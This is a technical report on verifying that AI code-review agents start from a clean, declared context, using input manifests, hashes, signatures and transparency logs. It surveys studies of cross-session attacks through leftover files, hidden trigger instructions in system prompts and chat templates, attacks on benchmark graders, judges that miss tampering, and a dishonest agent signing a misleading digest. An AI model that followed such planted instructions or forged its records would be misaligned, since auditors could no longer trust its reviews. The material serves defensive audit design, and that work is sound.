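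Harnesses also look for instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. In the versions that Li and colleagues examined, Claude Code and Codex search from the working directory up to the project root, while Gemini CLI also searches the subdirectories. According to *Memorix* (2026), these files can import other files. Claude Code also loads an instruction file from a directory when it accesses anything there. A copy of the reviewer's first request would therefore omit any instructions loaded later.

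Several harnesses add information about the working environment to the agent's context. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline include a list of file names, so a name like `restart-reset-accepted.md` could reveal the author's conclusion even if the reviewer never opens the file. Claude Code's snapshot of the repository includes the messages of the five most recent commits. Kimi CLI gives recent commits to its built-in exploring sub-agent. Li and colleagues found that vendors typically do not document these sources. A reviewer with a command line can also read the project's version history, unless the operator exports the files without it.

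Agents also leave things in a shared workspace, such as patches, tool outputs and copies of files they have read. According to *Memorix*, later sessions often read them again. For example, a reviewer looking for the tests might open the author's draft explanation.

Deleting the workspace does not reset a tool server. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes tool state that passes between agents and sessions through shared registries or saved data. A plugin can register code that stays active after the agent restarts, and standard logs would largely fail to record it.

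An orchestrator can also carry material between sessions on purpose. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Ansatz, a harness for mathematical research in which an agent called the curator tracks promising directions. If the operator allows sharing between projects, a new curator starts with the latest 20 lessons from earlier work. Restarted workers get a new model session but recover their private notes and the shared findings. This is sensible for research that lasts days, but an independent reviewer should not start with inherited material.

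If the harness declares such a summary as an input, the reviewer's context still counts as clean, even if the author wrote the summary, because the definition only rules out undeclared material. The auditor has to judge separately whether the declared inputs are suitable.

### Evidence that leftovers affect later sessions

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied this without an attacker. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user spent five turns putting a claim to a personal assistant, for example that throwing belongings away is never correct. The researchers then deleted the conversation, the temporary tool outputs and the runtime cache, and asked three neutral questions in a new session in the same workspace. Only notes the assistant had chosen to save could carry the claim into the new session. Across sixteen models and two harnesses, the new answers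 relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and in 35.6% where it had not.

The assistants chose what to save, so part of this gap could come from claims they would have favoured anyway. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, its rate fell to the level of runs without a note, which suggests that the notes themselves contribute to the gap. In 38.8% of runs, the saved version of a claim also had more authority than the user had given it. In the same way, an author's passing remark about restarts could reach a reviewer as a project rule.

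Newer models relied on the claim much less often. GPT-6-Sol did so in about 15% of runs in one harness and 13% in the other, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. A saved note still more than doubled the rate among the newer generation. The tasks were about personal advice, so these figures don't give a rate for code review. The 35.6% is still useful to auditors because it shows that answers often matched the claim when no note had carried it over. A reviewer that repeats the author's opinion may therefore not have received it.

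Deliberate interference can survive a more thorough reset. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave the second session a new container, a new home directory and no conversation history, but let it share the first session's workspace. They ran 270 cases with seven models in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. The interference succeeded through files left by the first session in 35.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and harness. The second session also used a tampered instruction package that steered the agent towards those files, so the rates probably overstate the danger from leftover files alone.

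In 53% of the runs, the agent completed the user's real task and also did what the attacker wanted, so a competent-looking review is poor evidence that the session was clean. A defence that reminded the agent where each file had come from, and had a separate reviewer advise on its actions in advance, reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 69.5% to 10.9%.

### Working directories and tool limits

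Starting the reviewer in an empty folder does not by itself isolate it. The working directory only determines where a program looks for files when it has no full path. The program keeps all the permissions of its user account, so it can still open the author's folder by its full path, read the home directory and contact the same local services. Jiang and colleagues make this point about Ansatz. The harness's role permissions don't isolate the process either. Its verifier has no memory tool for reading the other agents' findings, but that rule covers only the harness's own tools and does not lock the underlying files.

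A container can restrict the reviewer to the files the operator puts inside, but the operator still has to choose those files well. Liao and colleagues' second session ran in a new container and still received the first session's leftovers. Another option is to give the reviewer no tools, as the hosted version of Ansatz does with its models. The reviewer can then only return text, so it cannot open a stray file or run the tests.

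Two pipelines with identical role definitions may not enforce them equally. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) check an agent's work with six roles, each with its own session and fixed set of tools. Their system runs on either of two backends, the software that operates each agent. On the backend built with Anthropic's Claude SDK, an agent has only the tools its role permits, so a role limited to reading files has no command line to call. On the Codex backend, which they used in their experiments, the same limit is only an instruction in the prompt. They added an operating-system sandbox without network access for the roles that gather evidence, and describe the remaining difference as "a known fidelity gap between backends".

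"Read-only access" in a reviewer's role definition may be a hard limit or a request that the model usually follows. An auditor needs to know which backend ran the review and which limits were enforced in code. If only an instruction in the prompt kept the reviewer out of the version history, the auditor should treat that history as something the reviewer could have read.

### Continuity checks test for the opposite

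Some protocols, such as Xu and colleagues' identity protocol AgentDID, check that a session has not lost any of its context. The verifier computes a digest of its own copy of the conversation so far. The agent computes a digest of its copy, leaving out the new request, then signs the result and sends it back. If the digests match, the agent has not lost its context through a restart or a cache reset. This would be useful when a reviewer crashes halfway through the diff and the harness reloads its history. But a new reviewer should have no earlier context, and this check passes when that context is still there.

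If an auditor adapted the check to compare the agent's digest with a digest of the declared inputs, a match would show that the agent had those inputs, but not that it had nothing else. An agent that also held the author's transcript could leave it out of the calculation and return the same digest. Xu and colleagues' security proof treats a signed digest of anything other than the real context as a forged signature. But a dishonest agent has its own signing key, so it can sign a misleading digest without forging anything.

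### Listing the starting state

Calling a context clean is a claim about the session's whole starting state, which includes the text of the first request and everything the session could load or open afterwards. To support that claim, the operator needs not only a new session identifier but also a list of what is in the starting state and a way for someone else to check that the list is complete.

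In the running example, the operator could start the reviewer in a new container that holds only the reviewer's instructions, the specification, the diff and the test output. The home directory would be empty, the files would come without their version history, and the container would have no connection to the author's test server. The list would include those four items, the harness and its backend, any text the harness adds automatically, and the tools the reviewer can call. It could not cover state on the provider's servers, such as cached model state or stored memory, because the operator cannot inspect it.

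An auditor could compare this list with the reviewer's first request, as recorded by an independent gateway, and with the contents of the container. If the first request contains a commit message that is not on the list, the context was not clean, even if the message did not affect the verdict.

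## The input manifest: contents, canonical form, hashing and signing

An input manifest is a structured list of what the harness gave a role session, with a digest of each item. The operator can show outsiders this list without showing them the files. A manifest for the reviewer in the running example could look like this, where symbols such as `h_diff` stand for 256-bit digests:

```
{
  "type": "input-manifest/1",
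  "role": "reviewer",
  "session": "rev-7f3a",
  "task": "lock-after-five",
  "nonce": "N",
  "harness": {"name": "harness-x", "version": "2.4", "digest": "h_har"},
  "model": {"requested": "model-x", "temperature": "0.2", "max_output": 8000},
  "instructions": [
    {"name": "system-prompt.txt", "bytes": 2140, "digest": "h_sys"},
    {"name": "AGENTS.md", "bytes": 610, "digest": "h_ins"}
  ],
  "tools": {"name": "tools.json", "bytes": 1875, "digest": "h_tools"},
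  "inputs": [
    {"name": "spec.md", "bytes": 3302, "digest": "h_spec"},
    {"name": "change.diff", "bytes": 4871, "digest": "h_diff"},
    {"name": "test.log", "bytes": 12950, "digest": "h_log"}
  ],
  "first_request": {"bytes": 27316, "digest": "h_req"},
  "previous": "c_1"
}
```

The model entry is labeled "requested" because the harness knows only which model it asked for. Tool definitions belong in the list because the model reads them as text and they determine what else the reviewer can open. The `previous` field contains a digest that links this record to the author's. The reviewer model never receives the manifest.

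Digests of separate items do not show how the harness joined them. The harness could insert "the author has already checked restarts" between the diff and the test output, and every item would still match its digest. The manifest therefore also includes `h_req`, a digest of the complete first request. An auditor who obtains the request can confirm that it is the recorded one and look for text that belongs to no listed item. If an independent gateway forwarded the request, the gateway can hash the same bytes and compare the result with `h_req`.

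### From exact bytes to a signature

The harness builds and uses the manifest $M$ in five steps:

1. It reads each item into memory once and uses that copy both for hashing and for the request.
2. It computes a digest of each item, such as $h_{\text{diff}} = H(\text{change.diff})$.
3. It writes the manifest in canonical form and computes $d = H(\mathrm{canon}(M))$.
4. It signs $d$ with the reviewer session's private key before the first model call.
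5. When the verdict $v$ arrives, it signs the session's verdict record, which contains both $d$ and $H(v)$.

The harness should read each file only once, because a process that the author left running could change the file between two reads. The harness would then hash one version and send another. If the harness shortens a long test log to fit the model's context, the manifest should contain the digest of the shortened text. The harness should not tidy the inputs before hashing them. Removing extra spaces would give the same digest to diffs that differ only in spacing, and in languages such as Python, indentation changes what a program does.

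The manifest needs a standard form because JSON, the text format of the example, allows many ways to write the same data. `{"role":"reviewer","bytes":610}` and `{ "bytes": 610, "role": "reviewer" }` have the same meaning but different digests. The specification RFC 8785 defines one canonical form. It sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and fixes how to write numbers and special characters, so 610, 610.0 and 6.1e2 all become 610.

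RFC 8785 treats all numbers as floating-point values, which cannot represent every integer above $2^{53}$ exactly. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) presents a library for recording agents' steps that accepts no floating-point numbers or raw bytes in the data it uses to identify a step. The example manifest follows the same rule by storing the temperature as the text "0.2".

The first signature commits the harness to the inputs before there is a verdict, and the second ties the verdict to those inputs. Because both signatures use the same key, each signed message should begin with a label that identifies its type. Otherwise someone might present one type of record as the other. Pollard uses the same technique, called domain separation, with different labels for the digests of steps, results and whole records.

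### Why the harness should write the manifest

An agent that writes its own manifest can list one test log and use another. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) warn that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The conversation format they propose to the IETF therefore has separate fields for the agent that held the conversation and the tool that recorded it.

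*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a system for grading coding agents in which trusted code writes the manifest. After the agent stops, an isolated program without network access collects the files the agent changed. Because reading these files could have compromised the program, the trusted code checks the collected files against the permitted folders and size limits before writing the manifest with a digest of each file.

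SplitBench also labels each test result itself, since it started the environment that produced the result. This prevents a compromised environment from passing off one test's result as another's.

The researchers converted 180 tasks from two existing benchmarks to this design and tested them against 429 attacks on the grading. The benchmarks' original graders accepted 230 of the attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. The researchers admitted a converted task only after its attacks had failed, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. In a harder test, agents that could read all the grading code but not the expected answers still failed in 75% of their completed attempts. Most successes exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench.

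Trusted code can still fail when it reads hostile data. In one converted task, the grader reserved memory based on a number in the agent's output, so an agent could have exhausted the machine's memory by reporting a huge number. A review harness that parses the author's diff has a similar weakness unless it limits the diff's size first.

### Linking one record to the next

Signed records for the author, the reviewer and the adjudicator do not by themselves show that no fourth record is missing. A hash chain links them. If session $i$ has manifest digest $d_i$, its link is

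$$c_i = H\big(c_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i \,\|\, H(\text{output}_i)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining bytes end to end and $c_0$ is a public starting value, such as a digest of the task's name. Changing any record changes its own link and every later one. The reviewer's manifest already contains $c_1$ in its `previous` field, so the formula includes that value twice. This lets an auditor recompute the chain from the digests alone, without opening confidential manifests.

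The author's output is the diff, so $H(\text{output}_1)$ should equal `h_diff` in the reviewer's manifest. An auditor can compare the two hashes to confirm, without reading the author's session, that the reviewer received the recorded diff.

Joining bytes is safe here because each of the three parts is 32 bytes long. With parts of varying length, different data can produce the same bytes. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) signs a hash of a prompt's text followed directly by its identifier and other fields. As printed, the formula gives the same bytes for the text "approve" with identifier "12" as for the text "approve1" with identifier "2". Their software may encode the fields safely, but a developer who copied the printed formula would introduce this flaw. Writing each part's length in front of it prevents the problem, as does putting the parts in one canonical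 JSON object.

A manifest written before the first model call cannot list what the reviewer reads later. If the reviewer can open files or run tests, the harness needs to record each result as it arrives. Rajagopalan and Rao do this with a second kind of chain, which they update after every tool call or model response:

$$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(H_n \,\|\, \sigma_{\text{invocation}} \,\|\, \text{result}\big).$$

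Here $\sigma_{\text{invocation}}$ is the signature on the request that led to the result. Each request also contains a sequence number, and the software rejects a request whose number does not match the current state, so nobody can replay an old one. In the running example, the chain could start from $d$, and the harness could add the chain's last value to the record it signs with the verdict, so that the signed record would cover the whole session.

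### When a tree is better than a chain

To show that a review from January belongs to a chain that now has a million links, the operator has to supply two digests for every later record. A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one digest, the root, remains. For four records $r_1$ to $r_4$, with $L_i = H(0 \,\|\, r_i)$, the root is

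$$R = H\big(1 \,\|\, H(1 \,\|\, L_1 \,\|\, L_2) \,\|\, H(1 \,\|\, L_3 \,\|\, L_4)\big).$$

The prefixes 0 and 1 prevent anyone from presenting an inner digest as a record. To prove that $r_2$ is in the tree, the operator supplies $r_2$, $L_1$ and $H(1 \,\|\, L_3 \,\|\, L_4)$, and the auditor recomputes $R$ without seeing any other customer's review. With a million records, the proof needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

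Merkle trees and hash chains are easy to confuse. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* describes a Merkle-tree log with short proofs, but its formula for updating the root, $R_{t+1} = H(R_t \,\|\, H(M_{t+1}))$, produces a hash chain. A developer who used this formula could still detect changes but could not produce the short proofs.

Trees also suit histories that branch. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines trees and chains to record conversations between users and language models. Each question and its answer form one link in a chain, and regenerating an answer starts a new branch. The last digest of every branch goes into a tree for the conversation, and the roots of all the conversation trees go into a tree for the account. When a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces its root with a deletion marker that still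 commits to the earlier state. The prototype needed 0.9% extra storage in a test with 21 KB of text.

A chain is enough for three roles that run once each. If the operator repeats a review, a branching structure would keep the second attempt alongside the first.

### Four changes to the example

An auditor of the merged change can run four checks, which detect different kinds of tampering: hashing the stored files, verifying the signatures, comparing the prompt and tool digests with approved values, and recomputing the chain.

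If someone deletes a failed test from the stored log after the review, the log's digest no longer matches `h_log`. If they also write the new digest into the manifest, $d$ changes and the reviewer session's signature no longer verifies.

Suppose the operator ran the reviewer with a prompt telling it to approve any code that compiles. The manifest correctly contains the digest of that prompt, so every hash and signature matches. Only the comparison with the approved prompt's digest fails. The auditor must get the approved digest from a source other than the operator's records.

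Deleting a record breaks the chain if later records remain. Suppose a first review returns "fail", a second returns "pass", and the operator removes the first. The second review's `previous` field still contains the missing record's link, which does not match the link the auditor computes for the author's record. Removing records from the end leaves a shorter but valid chain, so to detect this the auditor needs to know the latest link from another source.

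Finally, the operator might take a "pass" from a harmless documentation change and file it with the manifest for the login change. The signed verdict contains the digest of the documentation change's manifest, which does not match the digest of the login change's manifest. Replacing the digest in the verdict invalidates the signature.

Tests of working systems are consistent with this reasoning. Syed and Silaghi made 1,470 changes to recorded data, and Pollard detected all of them and raised no false alarms on 120 unchanged records. Like Chen and colleagues' signature tests, this mainly confirms that the software performs its checks.

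*Verifiable Manifest Signing* better shows what each part contributes, because it reports tests with the parts removed one at a time. Removing signatures raised the share of invalid tool requests that the system accepted from 0.8% to 18.7%. Without freshness checks, the system detected only 22.8% of replayed requests, down from 99.1%. These figures are only indicative, since the paper's configuration table still has placeholders for the signature scheme and the number of runs. Around 20% of verifications failed at every workload size, many because of slow updates about revoked keys, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

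### When one party can rewrite everything

These checks are much weaker against an operator who holds the files, the harness and secret copies of the session keys. The operator can edit the test log, recompute `h_log`, `h_req` and $d$, re-sign, and then recompute every later link. This takes well under a second, and all the hashes and signatures then match. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) acknowledges the same limit in a system for sealing evidence about agent runs.

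To prevent this, someone else must hold a digest that the operator cannot change. The latest link is enough, because it depends on every earlier record. If the harness sends $c_3$ to the auditor after each merge, the operator can no longer alter that merge's records unnoticed. An operator who sends only one link a month can rewrite up to a month of records before sending it.

The second copy must also be outside the operator's control. Pollard includes a component that stores its final digests in a separate database and does not let that database share a file with the main records. This protects against accidents and an intruder who reaches only one database. Syed and Silaghi leave independent storage and access control to the operator, so the component does not protect against an operator who runs both databases.

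A timestamp authority is a simple outside witness. The harness sends it the record's digest, and the authority returns a signed statement of the digest and the time, usually in RFC 3161 format. The statement shows that the record existed by that time, and the authority never sees the review. But an operator could timestamp two versions of a record and later produce only the more convenient one.

A transparency log makes the second version visible. An outside service adds each submitted digest to a Merkle tree, signs the new root and returns a receipt. An auditor who requests all of the pipeline's entries would find both versions. The service can also prove that today's tree extends yesterday's, so it cannot remove an entry without detection. Browsers already rely on such logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

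SCITT, an IETF architecture, applies the idea to statements about supply chains. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the architecture to agents. The agent's operator signs a record of each important action, and an independent custodian runs the log.

A dishonest log operator could show one tree to the auditor and another to the merge server. Independent witnesses make this difficult. Each witness checks that a new root extends the last one it saw, then signs it. The auditor and the merge server accept only roots with enough of these signatures. NovaFabric uses witnesses for its log. In the system by Xing and colleagues, a user's devices instead exchange signed roots directly. Two conflicting roots signed by the server are evidence that it presented different histories.

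Registering the manifest's digest before the reviewer starts, as well as the verdict afterwards, helps an auditor notice discarded reviews. If the operator withholds a "fail" verdict or claims the review crashed, the entry has no verdict and the auditor can ask why. An operator can still rehearse reviews in private and register only a promising attempt. Outside custody prevents later changes to a record, but the record may have been false or incomplete from the start.

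### Items that are easy to guess

Publishing a digest can reveal the data behind it if the data has few possible values. If the reviewer's result must be "pass", "fail" or "questions", anyone who finds $H(v)$ in a public log can hash all three and see which one matches. A test log that is predictable except for a six-digit customer number has only a million possible versions, which an ordinary laptop can hash in seconds.

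A salt prevents this. The harness chooses a random 32-byte value $r$ for each item $x$ and records $H(r \,\|\, x)$. The operator stores $r$ privately, because anyone who has it can test guesses for $x$, and gives it to the auditor with the item. Password systems, by contrast, can store the salt next to the hash. A keyed hash, such as HMAC, is simpler to manage because it uses one secret key for many items, but anyone with the key can test guesses for all of them. Separate salts let the operator disclose one item without exposing the others to guessing.

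Identical items have different digests when they are hashed with different salts, so an auditor would need both salts to match the diff in the author's record with the one in the reviewer's manifest. It makes sense to leave approved prompts and long private files unsalted, and to salt verdicts and short items that contain personal data. Salts also help with deletion. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele discuss deleting personal data once the law no longer requires keeping it, while retaining a cryptographic commitment to it. If that commitment is an unsalted digest of a phone number, someone can still recover the number by guessing.

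If the operator redacts a password from an archived test log, the log no longer matches `h_log`. In such cases, NovaFabric adds a signed statement about the removal that does not reveal the secret. In a test with planted credentials, its repaired redaction rules removed all 14 credential types and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. For a review, the harness could sign digests of both the original and the redacted log.

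### Formats from software supply chains

A review pipeline can reuse three of the formats that software companies already use for signed statements about how they built their programs. One is the in-toto statement, which identifies one or more files by digest and attaches a typed block of claims about them, called the predicate. In the running example, the file would be the diff, and the predicate would contain $d$, the verdict and the session identifier.

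SLSA defines a predicate for software builds, with fields for the system that ran the build, the parameters it used and the files it depended on. For a review, these would correspond to the harness, the model settings and the inputs. An operator who copies this structure for reviews should give it its own predicate type, because an existing tool might otherwise treat the reviewer's session as the process that produced the code.

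DSSE supplies the signed envelope. The signature covers the payload's type and content, each with its length in front:

$$\texttt{"DSSEv1"} \;\; \mathrm{len}(\text{type}) \;\; \text{type} \;\; \mathrm{len}(\text{body}) \;\; \text{body}$$

The lengths prevent ambiguity, and the type prevents someone from presenting one kind of record as another. DSSE signs the stored bytes, so an auditor can verify the signature without a canonical form. The canonical form is still useful when two programs have to compute the same $d$ from the same data.

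NovaFabric signs the record of an entire agent session with DSSE. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that the supply-chain frameworks assume a sequence of steps, which fits poorly with agents that branch and retry. A single review fits the sequence well, but if the reviewer starts several sub-agents, the review would need additional links.

### What recent designs sign

Recent designs use similar cryptography but apply it to different things.

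| Design | What it signs or seals | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* | Each tool request, before it runs | A service with a protected key |
| Emirdag | Each important action | The agent's operator |
| Rajagopalan and Rao | Each prompt, and each update to the context | The agent's own key |
| Syed and Silaghi | A tree of model and tool steps | Left to the operator |
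| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | All recorded evidence from one run | A collector outside the agent's process |
| Birkholz and colleagues | A whole conversation | Whoever records it |
| Xing and colleagues | The state of all conversations in an account | The user and the server together |

Signing tool requests helps control what an agent may do, because the system can refuse a bad request before it runs. But a reviewer that only reads its prompt and returns a verdict makes no tool requests, so a record of signed requests would be empty. Records of context updates cover more of what the reviewer read. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack, with no false alarms, in tests on a platform from Rajagopalan's company.

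Pollard's tree computes a step's identifier from the step's input, its kind, its attempt number and the identifier of the step before it. If the author and the reviewer run the same test command after different earlier steps, the two runs have different identifiers. This prevents the reviewer from receiving the author's old result, which could happen with a cache that compared only the commands.

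Evidence about a whole run can include files, network calls and human approvals, but it is harder to collect. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and MCP tool call, but only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for. When its collector is unavailable, it drops events rather than delay the agent. That is reasonable for monitoring a live service, but a gate before a merge should stop instead, as the system in *Verifiable Manifest Signing* does when a required check fails.

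The conversation format from Birkholz and colleagues is the most natural one to use with an input manifest. It has entries for messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning, although some providers supply the reasoning only in encrypted form. For convenience, the draft's second version, dated 31 August 2026, repeats the session identifier and timestamps in a header that the signature does not cover. Someone could change the identifier there without invalidating the signature, so checking software should read it from the signed content.

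For the code review, the operator could publish the small manifest's digest in a transparency log and store the full conversation record privately. The harness would include the conversation record's digest in the final record it signs. An auditor with access to the conversation could then hash the system prompt, diff and test log from its first messages and compare the results with `h_sys`, `h_diff` and `h_log`.

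## What a matching hash does not show

Suppose an auditor of the login change obtains the specification, the diff and the test log, hashes each file, and finds all three digests in the reviewer's manifest, which has a valid signature. These checks do not establish that the reviewer saw the right input. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, note that a valid signature does not show that a record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true.

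To reach the conclusion, the auditor has to assume four more things:

1. The manifest lists everything that could have affected the review.
2. The listed items were correct before the harness hashed them.
3. The reviewer read the same bytes that the harness checked.
4. Any failed check stopped the run.

Any of these can be false while all the digests match.

### What the manifest leaves out

Many things can change a session's behaviour, and coverage is the share of them that its manifest lists. Operators can easily overestimate it, because they write only a small part of what the model receives. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Paixão, Tavares and colleagues intercepted the first model request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents, running each release in a new container with the same short prompt. In one release of Claude Code, the user's prompt made up 0.03% of the request. Almost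 all the rest came from the harness, including instructions, tool definitions and facts about the machine. This text changes between releases, often without a documented reason.

A manifest that listed only the specification, the diff and the test log would therefore have low coverage. The example manifest covers more because it also includes digests of the instructions, the tools and the complete first request. It still omits whatever the reviewer loads later and anything that happens to the request after it leaves the harness.

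*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much depends on what a manifest covers. Its benchmark, DIB-Bench, divides a deployed agent into six components, and a manifest holds a digest of each: the model, system prompt, tool definitions, document retrieval, software dependencies and a postprocessor that edits the model's output. The researchers altered one component at a time, for example by substituting another model or adding an unauthorised instruction to the prompt. They ran 120 tasks on the original system and on six altered versions, and did this nine times with different models and random seeds, for 7,560 scored examples.

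Simple scoring rules accepted 88.6% of the outputs from altered systems, a Qwen3-8B judge accepted 89.3%, and a GPT-5-nano judge accepted 94.1%. The manifest check accepted none. The judges accepted most of the outputs because they were grading answers, and the alterations left most answers correct. When prompted to look for signs of tampering instead, GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0% of the original system's outputs and 52.6% of those from the system with an altered prompt.

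Su and colleagues found that none of the judges could replace a check of the components themselves. That result is more useful than their conclusion that stronger judges miss more tampering. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because GPT-5-nano was also slightly more lenient towards the original system, and nearly half of the increase in missed tampering came from one of the six alterations.

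The manifest's perfect score follows from the design, since every alteration changed a listed component. Further tests with one model, Qwen2.5-7B, included components that the manifest did not list:

| Change | Component listed? | Effect on outputs | Manifest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | No | 33.3% differed | Passed |
| Instruction added through the chat template | No | 77.5% differed | Passed |
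| Hidden conditional instruction in the system prompt | Yes | Same decisions on ordinary tasks, 81.0% harmful with the trigger | Failed |
| Hidden conditional instruction in the chat template | No | Same decisions on ordinary tasks, 86.2% harmful with the trigger | Passed |

A chat template is the pattern software uses to join separate messages into the single text a model processes. The provider of a hosted model normally applies the template, so even a digest of the operator's complete request does not cover it. The conditional instructions took effect only when a particular word appeared in the input. Someone could similarly instruct the reviewer to pass any diff that mentions one customer's name, and its other reviews would look normal.

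### Why more test outputs may not help

Su and colleagues also prove a limit on what outputs can reveal. Let $A$ be the original system, $B$ the altered one and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution from which the test inputs come. The total variation distance, TV, between two output distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. The average output shift is

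$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(A(x), B(x))\big].$$

Now take any test $T$ that examines $N$ independent samples and then guesses whether the system is original or altered. The theorem gives

$$\big|\Pr[T = \text{altered} \mid B] - \Pr[T = \text{altered} \mid A]\big| \le N\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the difference between the test's rates of correct and false alarms. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the two rates are equal, so the test cannot detect the change, however many outputs it samples. The bound holds because the distance between the distributions of $N$ samples is at most $N$ times the distance for one sample, and the difference between the two rates cannot exceed the distance between the distributions. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 samples, the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points.

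If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, some test can tell the systems apart with an error rate below $\delta$, using about $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2/\delta)$ samples. For a shift of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an error rate of $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 738 samples. The auditor would also have to know which outputs to count.

The theorem applies only to inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. An auditor who tries unusual inputs may find the trigger, but if one input in 10,000 contains it, finding it takes about 10,000 attempts on average. The experiment is also not an exact case of the theorem. The altered systems made the same decisions as the original on the ordinary tasks, which suggests that $\varepsilon$ was small but does not prove that it was zero.

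The deployed models had between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. They and the GPT-5-nano judge are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the rates of harmful output may be very different today. Of the three models that received the hidden instruction in the system prompt, the largest followed it most reliably, in 100% of triggered cases, but newer models may be better at rejecting such instructions. The coverage results do not depend on the model's ability, because comparing digests does not involve the model.

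### Files behind the listed files

A manifest can also list a file but omit files it depends on. Suppose the reviewer runs the tests itself, and the manifest includes the test script but not the settings file the script reads. If someone edits the settings so that the script skips the lockout test, the script's digest still matches and the tests pass.

Many systems record an approval as the hash of one file, such as a deployment script, although the run reads many others. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often those other files change while the approved file stays the same. In 20 public repositories, 542 of 5,251 commits changed at least one file that the approved run would read. The approved file was unchanged in 296 of those 542 commits (54.6%). One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share is 43.6%. Hossen chose repositories where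 the approved file depends on others, so these figures do not describe software projects in general.

One of the projects has a policy program that reads from a separate file how many people must approve a high-risk change. Hossen changed that number from one to zero on a local copy, and a check of the approved program still passed.

Hossen calls the set of repository files that a run reads under its configuration the authority set, $A$. An approval that covers a set of files $S$ is sound when $S \supseteq A$ and exact when $S = A$. If a tool loads every file in a directory, a sound approval must also cover the list of files, or someone could add an unapproved file. Approving an entire commit is always sound, but any unrelated edit then requires a new approval.

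Determining $A$ is difficult. Hossen audited 30 candidate sets by hand and left only eight unchanged. In June 2026, Hossen also asked Codex and Claude Code to write approval records that could cover several files. In 62 runs, the agents computed the digest correctly 61 times, covered every necessary file 59 times and chose exactly the right set 24 times. For one cloud deployment, 16 runs produced five different sets. Two of the records from Claude Code omitted all 42 files that describe the infrastructure, yet their digests were correct for the files they included.

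An agent's list is useful as a proposal, but ordinary code should check it against another source. Some tools can report which files they loaded, and a project can maintain its own list of required files. An auditor of the login review could ask the operator to publish, before the reviews start, the items that every reviewer manifest must contain. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that in evaluations of agents, an omission can be seen only by comparison with a set that someone committed to earlier.

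Even a formal security design can assume that its records are complete. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes a system that checks every step between a user's authorisation and an agent's action in the outside world. One of its signed records, the context manifest, lists the material that the model received. The verifier can check the manifest's signature and digest, but Zheng and Yang state that the surrounding runtime must ensure the manifest covers all the bytes and tool outputs shown to the model. Their prototype blocked all 2,560 simulated attacks, but they ran it without a language model and did not test this assumption. If a harness added the author's note about restarts to the reviewer's prompt without listing it in the manifest, every signature would still be valid.

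### Items that were wrong before hashing

Suppose a customer asks for accounts to lock after five failed logins, even if the server restarts in between. A planning agent turns this request into a specification but leaves out the part about restarts. The harness hashes this incomplete specification, the reviewer compares the diff with it, and the change passes. All the digests match, even though the change doesn't handle restarts as the customer asked.

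Chen and colleagues measured this kind of failure in their main experiment on signed handoffs. In their pipeline, an orchestrator model reads a request, such as one for system access, and writes a handoff for the other agents. Two workers then propose settings, and a merger model decides. Each request mixes two mandatory requirements with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft. The researchers count an "unsafe commit" when the system carries out a decision that violates at least one of the original requirements.

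They compared several kinds of handoff. The basic structured version is a JSON list of requirements with no further checks. In the signed version, the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word and translates it into a formula that code can evaluate. The harness discards any quotation that does not appear in the request, signs the list and verifies it on receipt. It then tests the final decision against each formula. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to repair it. If the repaired decision also fails, the system refuses to act.

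With Qwen3-8B and three kinds of attack, signed handoffs reduced unsafe commits from 69.4% to 9.0%. The signature itself mattered when an intermediary rewrote a requirement before it reached the other agents. In these runs, an unsigned list with the same formulas led to unsafe commits 79.2% of the time, because the code enforced the forged requirement, while signed handoffs led to none. In the other two attacks, malicious text reached a worker or the merger directly, and the improvement came from checking the final decision.

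Much of this safety came from refusing to act. Even without an attack, the signed version refused in 39.6% of runs and decided correctly in 43.8%, the same share as the basic version. With two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, the signed version made slightly more unsafe commits than the basic one without an attack. The orchestrator sometimes extracted a requirement incorrectly, and the code then enforced the mistake.

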